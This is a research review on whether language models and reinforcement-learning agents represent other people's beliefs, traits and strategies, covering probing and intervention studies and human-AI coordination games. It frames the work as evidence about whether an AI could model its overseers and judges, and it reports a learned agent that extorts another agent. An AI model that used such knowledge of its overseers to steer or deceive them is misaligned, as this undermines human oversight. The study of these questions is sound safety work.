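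These gains come from positions chosen for a sharp difference between ratings, so they would not hold for chess as a whole. Jiao and colleagues also do not claim that Maia-2 normally adjusts to a player's rating in the last layer, since the rating enters the network earlier. But the result suggests a risk in certifying that an AI is ignorant of people, because a system could answer questions about its judges badly and still contain information about them that a little retraining would bring out.

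### Authors and users of text

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues more broadly that language models trained on text can model agents in a narrow sense. Most documents have an author with fairly consistent beliefs and some purpose in writing. If a text asserts that rutabagas are sentient, the best prediction of its next sentence depends on what else someone with that belief would probably believe.

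Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets. He trained a network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without telling it who wrote what. A linear classifier identified the type of author 98 per cent of the time from the network's activations at the fifth statement of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89 per cent of the time.

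He saw a similar pattern in an experiment on real text that Radford and colleagues published in 2017. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. The value of a single node indicated with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that value high or low controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints.

Andreas attributes beliefs to whichever author a language model is simulating, and does not conclude that the model has one set of its own. On his account, the models of 2022 inferred an author's beliefs only sometimes and in part.

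Recent models can often go further and identify the individual. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the author of a single text without internet access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews and their authorship had never been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also gave the right username for 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments.

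Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, named the writer of 92 per cent of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but named none correctly for the 91 stories by authors it did not know. Both models have had training beyond prediction, and Desai and colleagues studied only their answers, not their activations. Because the researchers asked for a name outright, the study does not show whether a model works out who is writing when nobody asks.

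Models also make inferences about the people they talk to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls these inferences the "user model" and looks for the neurons responsible for them. In one test, a user mentions enjoying the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model must then fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style summary about that user.

Probes for traits like these are easy to overinterpret. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the language model Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared these probes with a classifier that saw only the text of the conversations, broken into short fragments. It scored 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays written to give the trait away, so even a simple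 classifier could find it in the words. Garg concludes that the probes neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. He did not examine Karvonen's skill probe, but comparison with the untrained network provides a rougher check of the same kind.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) compared two cues to a user's gender: wording more typical of men or of women, and the name at the end of the message. Probes detected the wording with over 97 per cent accuracy at best, and the wording affected the models' answers. Probes detected the gender of the name with 71.7 per cent accuracy, but the name did not affect the answers. If the models kept a single record of the user's gender, both cues should feed into it and affect the answers. The models may instead have been responding to a style of writing.

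A user's preferences are closer to mental states than gender or age are. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes models given extra training on a task about users' preferences among flights. Probes could read estimates of those preferences from the middle layers onwards. But the models' choices were not noticeably worse when the estimates were less accurate, so the probes could not show that the models relied on these estimates. Because of the extra training, the results are also weaker evidence about what models learn from ordinary prediction.

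### A skill level is not yet a player

Karvonen's skill variable is a good example of a tracked trait because it differs between strong and weak players, and changing it changes the network's play as expected. But it may have little to do with the players themselves. No person chose the opening moves of his randomised games, yet the probe classified almost all of them as the work of weak players. "The quality of the moves so far" describes the variable at least as well as "the strength of the person playing".

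The writers in Andreas's encyclopedia have beliefs, but his network only had to learn which statements occur together in an article. Its training didn't show which statements were true, so it had no facts to distinguish from a writer's beliefs. It therefore didn't need to attribute mental states in the sense used here. Recognising a reviewer's prose is a different skill, and it fails for reviewers whose writing the system has never seen, whereas a general concept of people should still apply to them.

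Maia-2 suggests that a network can predict a lot about people without separating their beliefs from the facts. Suppose a beginner overlooks a threat to a bishop. Maia-2 could predict this by representing the threat and giving it less weight when the player's rating is low, which fits what Jiao and colleagues found. It need not represent the board as the beginner sees it, with the threat missing. A system that attributed a mental state to the beginner would need something like this second board, which it could use to work out which traps the beginner would fall into. The probes in the two chess studies tested only for representations of the real board.

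## Do language models represent what other people believe?

A network can predict a beginner's chess blunder without representing the board as the beginner sees it. Stories make it easier to test whether a network represents someone's beliefs separately from the facts, because the writer can say exactly what a character saw. A researcher can then ask the network both what the character believes and what is true.

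Psychologists have used the false-belief test with children since the 1980s. In a version for language models, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. Noor still believes the pitcher contains oat milk, so a model that answers with the pitcher's actual contents gets her belief wrong.

A companion story in which Noor sees the swap is just as important. The right answer is then almond milk, and a model that has only learnt that characters in such stories are always mistaken will get it wrong. A network that answers both versions correctly by keeping Noor's view separate from the facts represents a mental state and attributes it to her, which the chess studies did not look for.

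### Noor's view and the reader's view

Noor's story comes from BigToM, a set of test stories. Zhu, Zhang and Wang used it in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) to study two models with about seven billion weights each, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. They gave each model a story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the output of its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. For each head, they fitted one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

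Linear probes could read whether the statement was true from many of Mistral's attention heads. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate on held-out stories. Noor accepts a true statement if she saw the swap and a false one if she did not, so her view depends on whether two facts match and can't be computed as a weighted sum of them. If a linear probe can read her view, the network has probably already combined what happened with what she saw.

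Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations of the most informative heads in the direction that a probe associated with statements the character believes but the facts contradict. The table gives the share of belief questions that each model answered correctly. The last column counts a pair of stories only if the model got both versions right.

| Model | Change to the heads | Character saw the event | Character did not see it | Both right |
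|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral | random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral | belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek | none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek | random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

For Mistral, this is good evidence that the answers depend on what the probes detect. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker, because that model did much better on mistaken characters but worse on informed ones, and it got hardly any more pairs right than before. The change seems to have made it more likely to call any character mistaken.

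### How a larger model looks up a belief

A probe can find a belief without showing how the network computed it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to trace the whole computation, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Unless the story says otherwise, neither can see what the other does. The model should answer "beer" if asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" if asked what he believes is in the cup.

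Their account relies on an operation they call a lookback, which works rather like a cloakroom ticket. The model stores a label next to some information and carries a copy of the label forward. When the copy matches the stored label, the model fetches the information. For the question about Bob's bottle, the steps are:

1. The model numbers things by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are all second.
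2. It copies the numbers for Bob and the bottle to the place where it processes the word "beer", next to the number for the drink. This binds character, object and drink together.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their numbers to the end of the prompt. They match the numbers stored at "beer", so it retrieves the drink's number, "first".
4. It uses that number as a new label to find the first drink, and retrieves the word "beer" itself.

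Prakash and colleagues tested this account by running the model on two stories and copying activations from one run into the other. Suppose the original story's question is what Carla believes is in her cup, and the answer is "coffee". In the other story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". When the researchers copied the activations at the end of the prompt from a layer after the 56th, the model gave the other story's answer in all 80 test cases, because by that point the activations held the word itself.

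When the researchers copied the activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both questions. The lookback account predicts this answer because the activations at that stage hold only the number "first", and the first drink in the original story is beer. If the model had simply carried the answer forward, it would have answered "tea" here too.

The researchers also tested the binding step by swapping the order of a story's two sentences, which changes the drinks' numbers but not the drinks. They then copied the activations for each drink from this version into the model as it processed the original story. The activations for "beer" still represented beer but now carried the numbers that belonged to Carla and her cup. The model answered with the other drink, most reliably when the researchers copied the activations in layers 33 to 38.

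If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should say that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story with such a sentence into one where Bob could not see Carla. Copying the activations for the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink when done in layers 10 to 23. Copying those for the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between these two ranges, neither worked alone, but copying both did. This fits a third lookback, because changing only one of two matching labels would stop them from matching. The researchers could not establish what this lookback retrieves, but they think it is probably the number of the character being observed.

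The interventions are strong evidence for the numbering and binding steps, at least in these stories. But the prompt told the model to track each character's beliefs and explained that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. The characters in the Bob and Carla stories also never hold false beliefs, since they either know what a container holds or have no belief about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism carries over to BigToM, where characters can be mistaken.

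Numbering and binding could also track which parcel is in which van. Only the visibility step deals with perception, and it is the least understood part of the account.

### Belief and reality in models trained only to predict

All these models had received further training to follow instructions, so it is unclear how much of the ability comes from learning to predict text. Prakash and colleagues found that, on the stories in which one character can see another, Qwen2.5-14B answered 43 per cent of questions correctly before instruction training and 91 per cent after it.

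Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, ran their main tests on base models, which are trained only to predict text. A typical prompt reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or what colour the cup really is. They randomised the order of the clauses so that models could not succeed by always repeating the last colour. They also gave worked examples first, in different wording, because the base models otherwise tended to repeat the last colour when asked about reality. With these examples, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B gave the believed colour 90 to 98 per cent of the time when asked about belief, and the real colour 97 to 100 per cent of the time when asked about reality.

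Steele and colleagues first looked for a part of the activations that controls the colour the model gives as Anna's belief. They found one, but it controlled the model's answer about the real colour almost as strongly. So the model did not store the colour in a place reserved for beliefs.

A different part of the activations, at the end of the question, separated the two views. The researchers copied that part from a prompt about somebody's belief about another object, in another colour, into a question that normally produced "red". The model now answered "blue", which is what Anna believes about the cup. This happened in all 90 test cases for each model. The copied activations evidently specified whose view to report, because if they had carried the colour, the model would have named the other object's colour. Removing that part from an ordinary run cut OLMo-2's accuracy on belief questions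 from 96 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

The same study tested beliefs that the model had to infer. In these prompts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99 per cent of cases. Three models with three billion weights failed this kind of task or solved it unreliably, while three with seven billion solved it regardless of the order of events.

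Other results also suggest that this ability comes from learning to predict text. *Mechanist* (2026), a report on an AI system that does research, describes attention heads that form while Pythia-1B is trained on prediction. As these heads formed, the model got better at separating a stated belief from a fact, and disabling them hurt its performance more. Pythia-1B may manage this despite being smaller than the models that failed Steele and colleagues' task because its prompts state the belief outright. Steele and colleagues also cite *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which compares 41 models and finds that larger ones are more sensitive to what characters know.

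It is less clear that the networks have learnt something specific to minds. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report the same arrangement for fiction, past times and counterfactuals. The networks may have a general way of separating what is true in different contexts, and a person's beliefs may be just one of those contexts. If so, a network might learn much of this from text that never mentions a mind, such as engineering reports that compare a planned bridge with the one that was built.

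### When a character can see after all

A model can pass every false-belief question by following the rule that people look for things where they left them. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a good score can be, using short videos with text descriptions in which two figures move between three rooms on a grid. A figure sees what happens outside its room only if the door is open.

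Given both video and text, GPT-4o was right about a figure's belief 100 per cent of the time when the figure had missed the event and 6.2 per cent when the figure had seen it. Human participants scored 99.9 per cent in both cases. Given only text, Llama-3.3-70B scored 100 per cent when the figure had missed the event and zero when the figure had seen it. Li and colleagues think such models rely too heavily on a pattern learnt from false-belief tests. But Doubao-1.5-Pro, also given only text, answered every question about a figure's own belief correctly. When asked what one figure thinks another believes, it got both versions right for only 51 per cent of pairs.

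Li and colleagues also found that probes could read the figures' beliefs from the attention heads of two smaller video models. In LLaVA-Next-Video, changing those heads raised the share of story pairs with both answers right from 0.8 to 22 per cent, still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In Qwen2-VL, it raised accuracy from 26.6 to 60.4 per cent for figures who had seen the event and left it at about 97 per cent for those who had not. These accuracies imply that both answers were right in at least 57 per cent of pairs, but the paper reports 31.2 per cent, so at least one number looks wrong. The intervention results are therefore weaker evidence than Zhu and colleagues' results for Mistral.

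Ullman had raised a similar objection in 2023, after finding that GPT-3 passed standard false-belief stories but failed when they were changed in ways a person would consider trivial. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories on the same principles, in case newer models had seen the originals. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, said that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself.

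The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini with reasoning switched on. On ten of the fourteen altered stories, each model scored between 8.5 and 10 out of 10, compared with 7 for Claude without reasoning. On the other four, GPT-5 scored 1 out of 4 and the rest scored 0.

In one of those four, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. This seems wrong because the flower is in plain view, so Adu would see where it was as soon as he came in. Claude treated Adu as if he could not see the flower, the same mistake that GPT-4o made with the open door.

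De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find, and doubt that it gives them a new kind of understanding. Their test has only fourteen stories, so it is better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how common they are. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and its successors may have overcome these failures.

Wording can affect internal representations as well as answers. Bortoletto and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' representations of other people's beliefs shift when the prompt changes. Steele and colleagues had more encouraging results in one instruction-trained model, where the activations they had identified using only "believes" also selected Anna's view when the verb was "reckons" or "is convinced". Size may help too, since Qwen2.5-14B met their accuracy requirements on all five samples of test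 sentences, while the seven-billion-weight version did so on only one. But the sentences were short and about colours, and changing the verb is a mild test.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

A system that can say what its overseers believe is a threat to them only if it can use that knowledge. Early models had trouble even with predicting what a mistaken character would do. Zhu and colleagues list results on BigToM for stories in which the character has missed the crucial event:

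| Model | Says what the character believes | Predicts what the character will do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 81% |
| Claude | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 19% |

All three models predicted the action correctly at least 97 per cent of the time when the character had seen the event. So they often predicted that a mistaken character would act as if she knew the truth, even when they answered questions about her belief correctly. Identifying beliefs and predicting actions still seem to share some internal representation. When Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found using belief questions to questions about actions, Mistral's accuracy on mistaken characters rose from 30 to 40 per cent.

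Newer models probably do better. De Haan and colleagues used altered stories to ask about characters' actions and feelings as well as their beliefs, and the reasoning models answered most of the questions correctly. But they did not compare stated beliefs with predicted actions for the same stories, as the BigToM figures do.

Even a perfect score on such questions would not show that a model uses other people's beliefs when it chooses its own actions. An assistant might say correctly that a colleague has not read an email, then write to him as if he had. Similarly, the models trained to recommend flights held information about a user's preferences but did not clearly rely on it. According to Steele and colleagues, Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that theory-of-mind benchmarks assume a self-consistency that language models lack. The newer studies do not settle whether models act on what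 they represent about others, because they too test models with questions about characters in stories and give them no chance to act on the answers.

### What prediction produces when people are in the text

Base models learnt to distinguish Anna's belief from the facts, although nobody trained them to track beliefs. A large model trained on ordinary text is therefore likely to represent some of what people believe, whether or not its makers want it to. Such a system seems unlikely to become highly capable without also modelling people.

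The representation may still be fairly simple. The binding of a character, an object and its contents that Prakash and colleagues found closely resembles what Butterfill and Apperly call registration, which does not require a concept of belief. Butterfill and Apperly's test of mistaken identity could help distinguish registration from a fuller concept of belief. Suppose Bob sees Carla fill the cup but does not know that she is also the restaurant's owner. A network with the fuller concept should predict that he will not say the owner filled it. None of these experiments includes such a case.

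Some evidence suggests that language models have a more general concept of people. Zhu and colleagues' belief direction affected answers to several kinds of question, and *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports "suggestive evidence" that language models use shared machinery for reasoning about minds and for working out what a speaker means. But the experiments that looked inside a network all used characters in a text or video. They did not test whether the network applies the same machinery to the person reading and judging its answers.

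The results also depend on the networks' training data. Ordinary text is full of people who notice, forget, suspect and turn out to be wrong, and writers often say who saw what. A network trained to predict such text can therefore learn from explicit descriptions of how seeing, believing and acting are related. A system trained only on physics data or games of Go has no such descriptions to learn from, so these experiments are weak evidence about what it would learn.

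## Does a learner rewarded only for winning model its partners and opponents?

A learner rewarded only for winning gains from information only if it changes what the learner should do, whereas a predictor gains from any information that improves its forecasts. Suppose, for example, that a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and that the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.25 points a round. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, meaning the choice that scores highest on average against this opponent.

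An equilibrium player uses a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In this game, it picks each move at random with probability one third. It averages 0 a round against any opponent, so it gives up the 0.25 that paper would average here. But a player who always chose paper would lose every round to an opponent who switched to scissors.

If the opponent never changes, a learner can earn 0.25 a round without an internal variable that represents the opponent. Training rewards paper more than the other moves, so the learner ends up playing only paper. This is a fitted response, since the learner would play paper against any opponent.

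Now suppose there are three equally common kinds of opponent, each favouring a different move in the same proportions. Across all of them every move is equally common, so any fixed way of playing earns 0. A learner that remembers earlier rounds can do better. If the opponent opens with rock, the chance that it favours rock rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The chance of rock in the next round is then 0.375, and paper earns 0.0625 on average. After two rocks in a row, paper earns 0.125, and over a long match the learner's earnings approach 0.25 a round.

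The most that a learner can gain from knowing a trait *z* of the other player is

*G* = E[max *u*(*a*, *z*)] − max E[*u*(*a*, *z*)],

where *u*(*a*, *z*) is the expected reward of action *a* against a player with that trait, E is the average over players, and the maximum is over actions. On the left, the learner picks the best action for each player. On the right, it has to pick one action for all of them. With the three kinds of opponent, *G* is 0.25 − 0, or 0.25.

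*G* is zero whenever one action is best against every opponent. Suppose one opponent plays rock half the time and another plays it 80 per cent of the time, with the remaining moves split evenly. Paper is the best response to both, earning an average of 0.25 against the first and 0.7 against the second. A learner rewarded for winning would therefore not benefit from telling these opponents apart, though a predictor would, because its forecasts for them should differ.

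A learner has reason to track who it is facing if it meets agents that differ, remembers what they have done, and does best by treating them differently. An AI whose work goes to several human reviewers could meet all three conditions if it remembers their past verdicts and they object to different things. But training does not always produce tracking, even when it would be useful.

### Cooks of different speeds

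*Overcooked* is a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a reward for every soup they deliver. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used a simplified version to test when a learner comes to represent its partner. Their learner was a recurrent network, which carried a memory of 128 numbers from one step to the next. It earned rewards for delivering soup and, early in training, for putting onions in the pot and cooking them. It was never trained to predict or describe its partner.

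Each partner consisted of two networks that the researchers had trained and then frozen, one for preparing ingredients and one for serving. The researchers varied how long the partner had to wait between actions, separately for each task, so a partner could be quick at preparing onions and slow at serving. The learner had an extra action that told its partner which task to do, and the best instruction depended on which task that partner did faster.

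In training, the waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps. The researchers then tested the learner with new partners whose waits were 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps. Waits of 2 and 3 steps were used in both training and testing, so some of the test partners may not have been entirely new.

The study compared the full learner with three other agents: one without memory, one trained with a single partner, and one that met the full range of partners but could not direct them. Across five kitchens, the full learner earned more than the first two. It was also better at giving partners the task they were faster at.

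Linear probes could predict a partner's speed from the full learner's memory. At the start of an episode they were no more accurate than probes fitted to random numbers, but they improved as the two cooks worked together. The probes were much less accurate for the agent that could not direct its partner. They did worse on it than on the agent that had trained with only one partner.

That last result is odd, because an agent trained with one partner gains nothing by distinguishing partners. Some information about speed probably gets into memory anyway, since a fast cook fills the pots sooner. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not report probes on an untrained network, so it is hard to tell how much of the information was there only because the observations contained it. The gap between the agent that could direct its varied partners and the one that could not is better evidence, because both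 had memory and met the same range of partners. But directing a partner changes what it does, so the two agents did not see quite the same behaviour.

The learner had to wait two steps between actions. When the researchers made it faster, it settled on a way of working that did not depend on its partner. The calculation for rock-paper-scissors would predict this, because a cook who can do nearly everything alone gains little from knowing how fast the other cook is.

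In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped and then recovered. The learner had the first partner spend most of its time on one task and the second partner on the other. After the switch, the learner's memory also shifted towards the patterns seen in episodes played entirely with the second kind of partner.

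The researchers also trained "blind" learners, which could observe only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. The partners here only prepared ingredients, and ranged from competent cooks to ones that acted entirely at random. With new partners, blind learners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

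The comparison with the agent without memory is not very informative, because a cook who sees only one square and remembers nothing cannot keep track of what is in the pot. The comparison with single-partner training is fairer and shows that training with varied partners helped, but the blind learner may not have estimated its partner's competence. It could have learnt a routine that works with both good and bad partners, such as trying to collect soup and fetching another onion whenever there is no soup.

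Mon-Williams and colleagues studied one cooperative game with artificial partners, and for each kitchen they kept the best of five training runs. The learner tracked its partner's speed, a trait that doesn't involve anything the partner sees or believes. They also did not edit the learner's memory to make a slow partner register as fast, so they did not directly test whether the learner used the information that the probes detected. The closest test was changing the partner halfway through an episode, when the learner's memory and its instructions shifted together.

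### Teammates in capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind had already found information about other players in agents trained on a much richer game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), they trained 30 agents together to play capture the flag, in which two teams try to carry each other's flags home. Each agent saw only the picture on its own screen and the points it scored. The agents played on randomly generated maps, with teammates and opponents drawn from the same group.

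The researchers then fitted a linear probe for each of 200 facts about the game, such as whether the agent had seen its teammate recently. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91 per cent on a scale where guessing scores 50, compared with 70 per cent for an agent trained by self-play. They also found a single neuron that was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 training games this information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games it was concentrated in one.

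Reward for winning did not produce this result by itself. An agent rewarded only at the end of each match learnt nothing, so the successful agents also earned internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, including a teammate picking up the flag. The training process adjusted these rewards to make winning more likely. The agents also trained on extra tasks, such as predicting their next reward. These signals may have contributed to the neuron for the teammate's flag. Flag status also appears on the players' screens, so the network could have read some of it from there without watching other players.

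These facts are about the current state of the game and include nothing about what a teammate believes. A neuron for who has the flag would work the same way for any teammate, so it tracks what another player is doing without identifying what sort of player it is.

The agents beat strong human players, but two professional games testers, playing as a team on one complicated map, could consistently beat a fixed pair of agents after six hours of practice. The testers studied the agents' favourite routes, drew maps of them, and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. They had built a model of their opponents, and the agents did not counter it. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 per cent of the time, even after twelve hours of practice.

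### Working out an opponent's strategy during play

More recent studies use sequence models, networks that can use the whole history of an episode to choose an action. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained such models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

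The learners spent half their games playing other learners and half playing simple fixed opponents. Each fixed opponent followed five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The best response varies widely between opponents. Against one that always cooperates, a learner should always defect, but against one that copies the learner's last move, it should cooperate for most of the game. The learners received no label for their opponent.

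Weis and colleagues trained an agent against varied fixed opponents. It learnt to identify its opponent's strategy and switch to the best response within a single game, without any change to its weights. Learners trained against a mix of fixed opponents and other learners came to cooperate with each other. When each learner met only one other learner, both ended up defecting. Learners also ended up defecting when they trained against the mix but were told at the start who they were facing.

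They attribute the cooperation to extortion. They froze an agent that adapts to its opponent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learnt to play so that cooperating was the frozen agent's best option, and then took more than its share of the reward. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. A learner that has been told its opponent's strategy has no need to adapt during the game, so this extortion cannot begin.

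The behaviour Weis and colleagues observed is fairly strong evidence that the network tracks a trait of its opponent, although they did not use probes. Two opponents can produce the same outcome in one round but call for different moves in the next, so the network has to retain information from earlier rounds. One of their two training methods also taught the network to predict moves and rewards. The other, ordinary reinforcement learning, led to cooperation too, so cooperation did not require training in prediction.

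The extorting agent, by contrast, trained against a single frozen opponent, so it had no need to tell that opponent from others. It learnt to steer another agent's behaviour simply because doing so increased its reward. In *CooT* (2025), transformers learn to coordinate with a partner during play in the cooperative game *Overcooked*.

### Winning without knowing the opponent

DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player at chess, shogi and Go, although it seems to meet few of the conditions for tracking opponents. It learnt by self-play against its own network, so its opponents did not vary in the way that people do. Its input covers the last eight board positions but does not identify the players.

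Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against every opponent, such as 0 in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent's mistakes cannot leave the equilibrium player worse off, so the player does not need to predict them.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In each, an AI chooses left or right, and then a person chooses left or right. In the competitive game, the AI picks the branch where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points, but the person makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, so the AI picks the branch where a perfect partner would earn them 8. The person's mistake leaves them both with 1,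 the worst result in the game.

Self-play also works better as a training method in competitive games than in cooperative ones. As Jha, Carvalho and colleagues explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), a learner that earns rewards by exploiting its opponent keeps pushing that opponent into new behaviour, which gives the learner new experience. Two cooperating learners can stop exploring once they find an arrangement that works, because neither gains by changing its behaviour alone.

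Actual programs only approximate equilibrium play, so a policy trained to exploit one particular program may still find weaknesses in it. But a program can play well without a model of its opponent, which counts against the idea that a system must understand people to beat them. Board games make this easier, however, because the rules list every move a human player can make, whereas the people supervising an AI can do things that its training environment never included.

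### Why self-play agents make poor partners for people

Carroll and colleagues tested the cooperative half of their argument in *Overcooked*. They trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of AI agents. They also recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to imitate the players, and trained another agent to cooperate with that network. For testing, they used a second imitation network, trained on different recordings, in place of a human partner.

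The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the simulated person, often no better than the network that only imitated people. The agent trained with a model of people did much better. In a study with 60 real users, it scored higher than the agents trained by self-play or in a population in three of the layouts, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller with real people than with the simulated person, perhaps because real people learnt how the agents behaved and adapted to them.

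Some of the failures were easy to see. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for its human partner to deliver soup from it while the partner was filling the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained by self-play or in a population usually moved in only one direction for each part of the job. When an agent met a person coming the other way, it kept bumping into them until they gave way.

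Carroll and colleagues say that these agents "expect" the other player to be like themselves, but the agents need not contain a separate expectation. Each agent has a policy fitted to playing with a copy of itself, and it follows the same policy when its partner is a person. In chess this does little harm, because a worse opponent is easier to beat.

In a simple game from Jha and colleagues, players trained by self-play can fail to coordinate with a new partner even when that partner makes no mistake. Two players, red and blue, must go to different target squares, one up and one down. Self-play pairs may settle on red going up and blue going down, or the reverse. Either arrangement works perfectly within a pair, but if half the pairs adopt each one, a red player and a blue player from different pairs will choose the same square half the time.

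Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The imitation network behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it might prepare an agent for a wider range of situations even if the network did not resemble a person. They thought this unlikely because population training should have had the same benefit and did not. But they suggested that self-play might be enough if an agent trained in many different kitchens, since it might then learn more general ways of cooperating.

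### Cooperating with people without learning from them

Later researchers improved cooperation without recordings of people. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained a cook with a collection of self-play agents, including less skilled copies saved earlier in their training. The cook scored higher with human partners than agents trained by self-play, in an ordinary population, or with a model of people. The participants also strongly preferred it.

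This method depends on how well the collection covers what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which tomato soup takes more work than onion soup for the same reward. Agents trained for reward make only onion soup, so the collection contains no partner who likes tomatoes. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the trained agent spoils it, because it has learnt that partners differ in skill but not that they differ in taste.

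In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) trained agents to follow deliberately different conventions, then trained a partner to work with all of them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, this partner was the only agent that scored higher with people, on average, than an expert human partner did, and the margin was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Ordinary self-play had found a convention that suited about half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

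Following a suggestion from Carroll's group, Jha and colleagues trained one agent by self-play in kitchens from a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ layouts. When it cooked with people, it outscored agents trained with varied partners, and the participants rated it above all the other methods. In the game with two target squares, a similar agent scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, where a perfect responder would score 0.955. Training in varied surroundings gave much of the benefit that earlier researchers had expected from training with varied partners.

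So a learner can cooperate better with strangers without necessarily learning to tell them apart. Across many kitchens, a convention such as "always use the top pot" is useless, so the learner has to rely on habits that suit the task in front of it, and those habits may also suit people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier could not detect a partner's skill from the activations of an agent trained by Jha's method. This is weak evidence that the agent does not represent partner skill, but it is consistent with the agent having trained only with itself.

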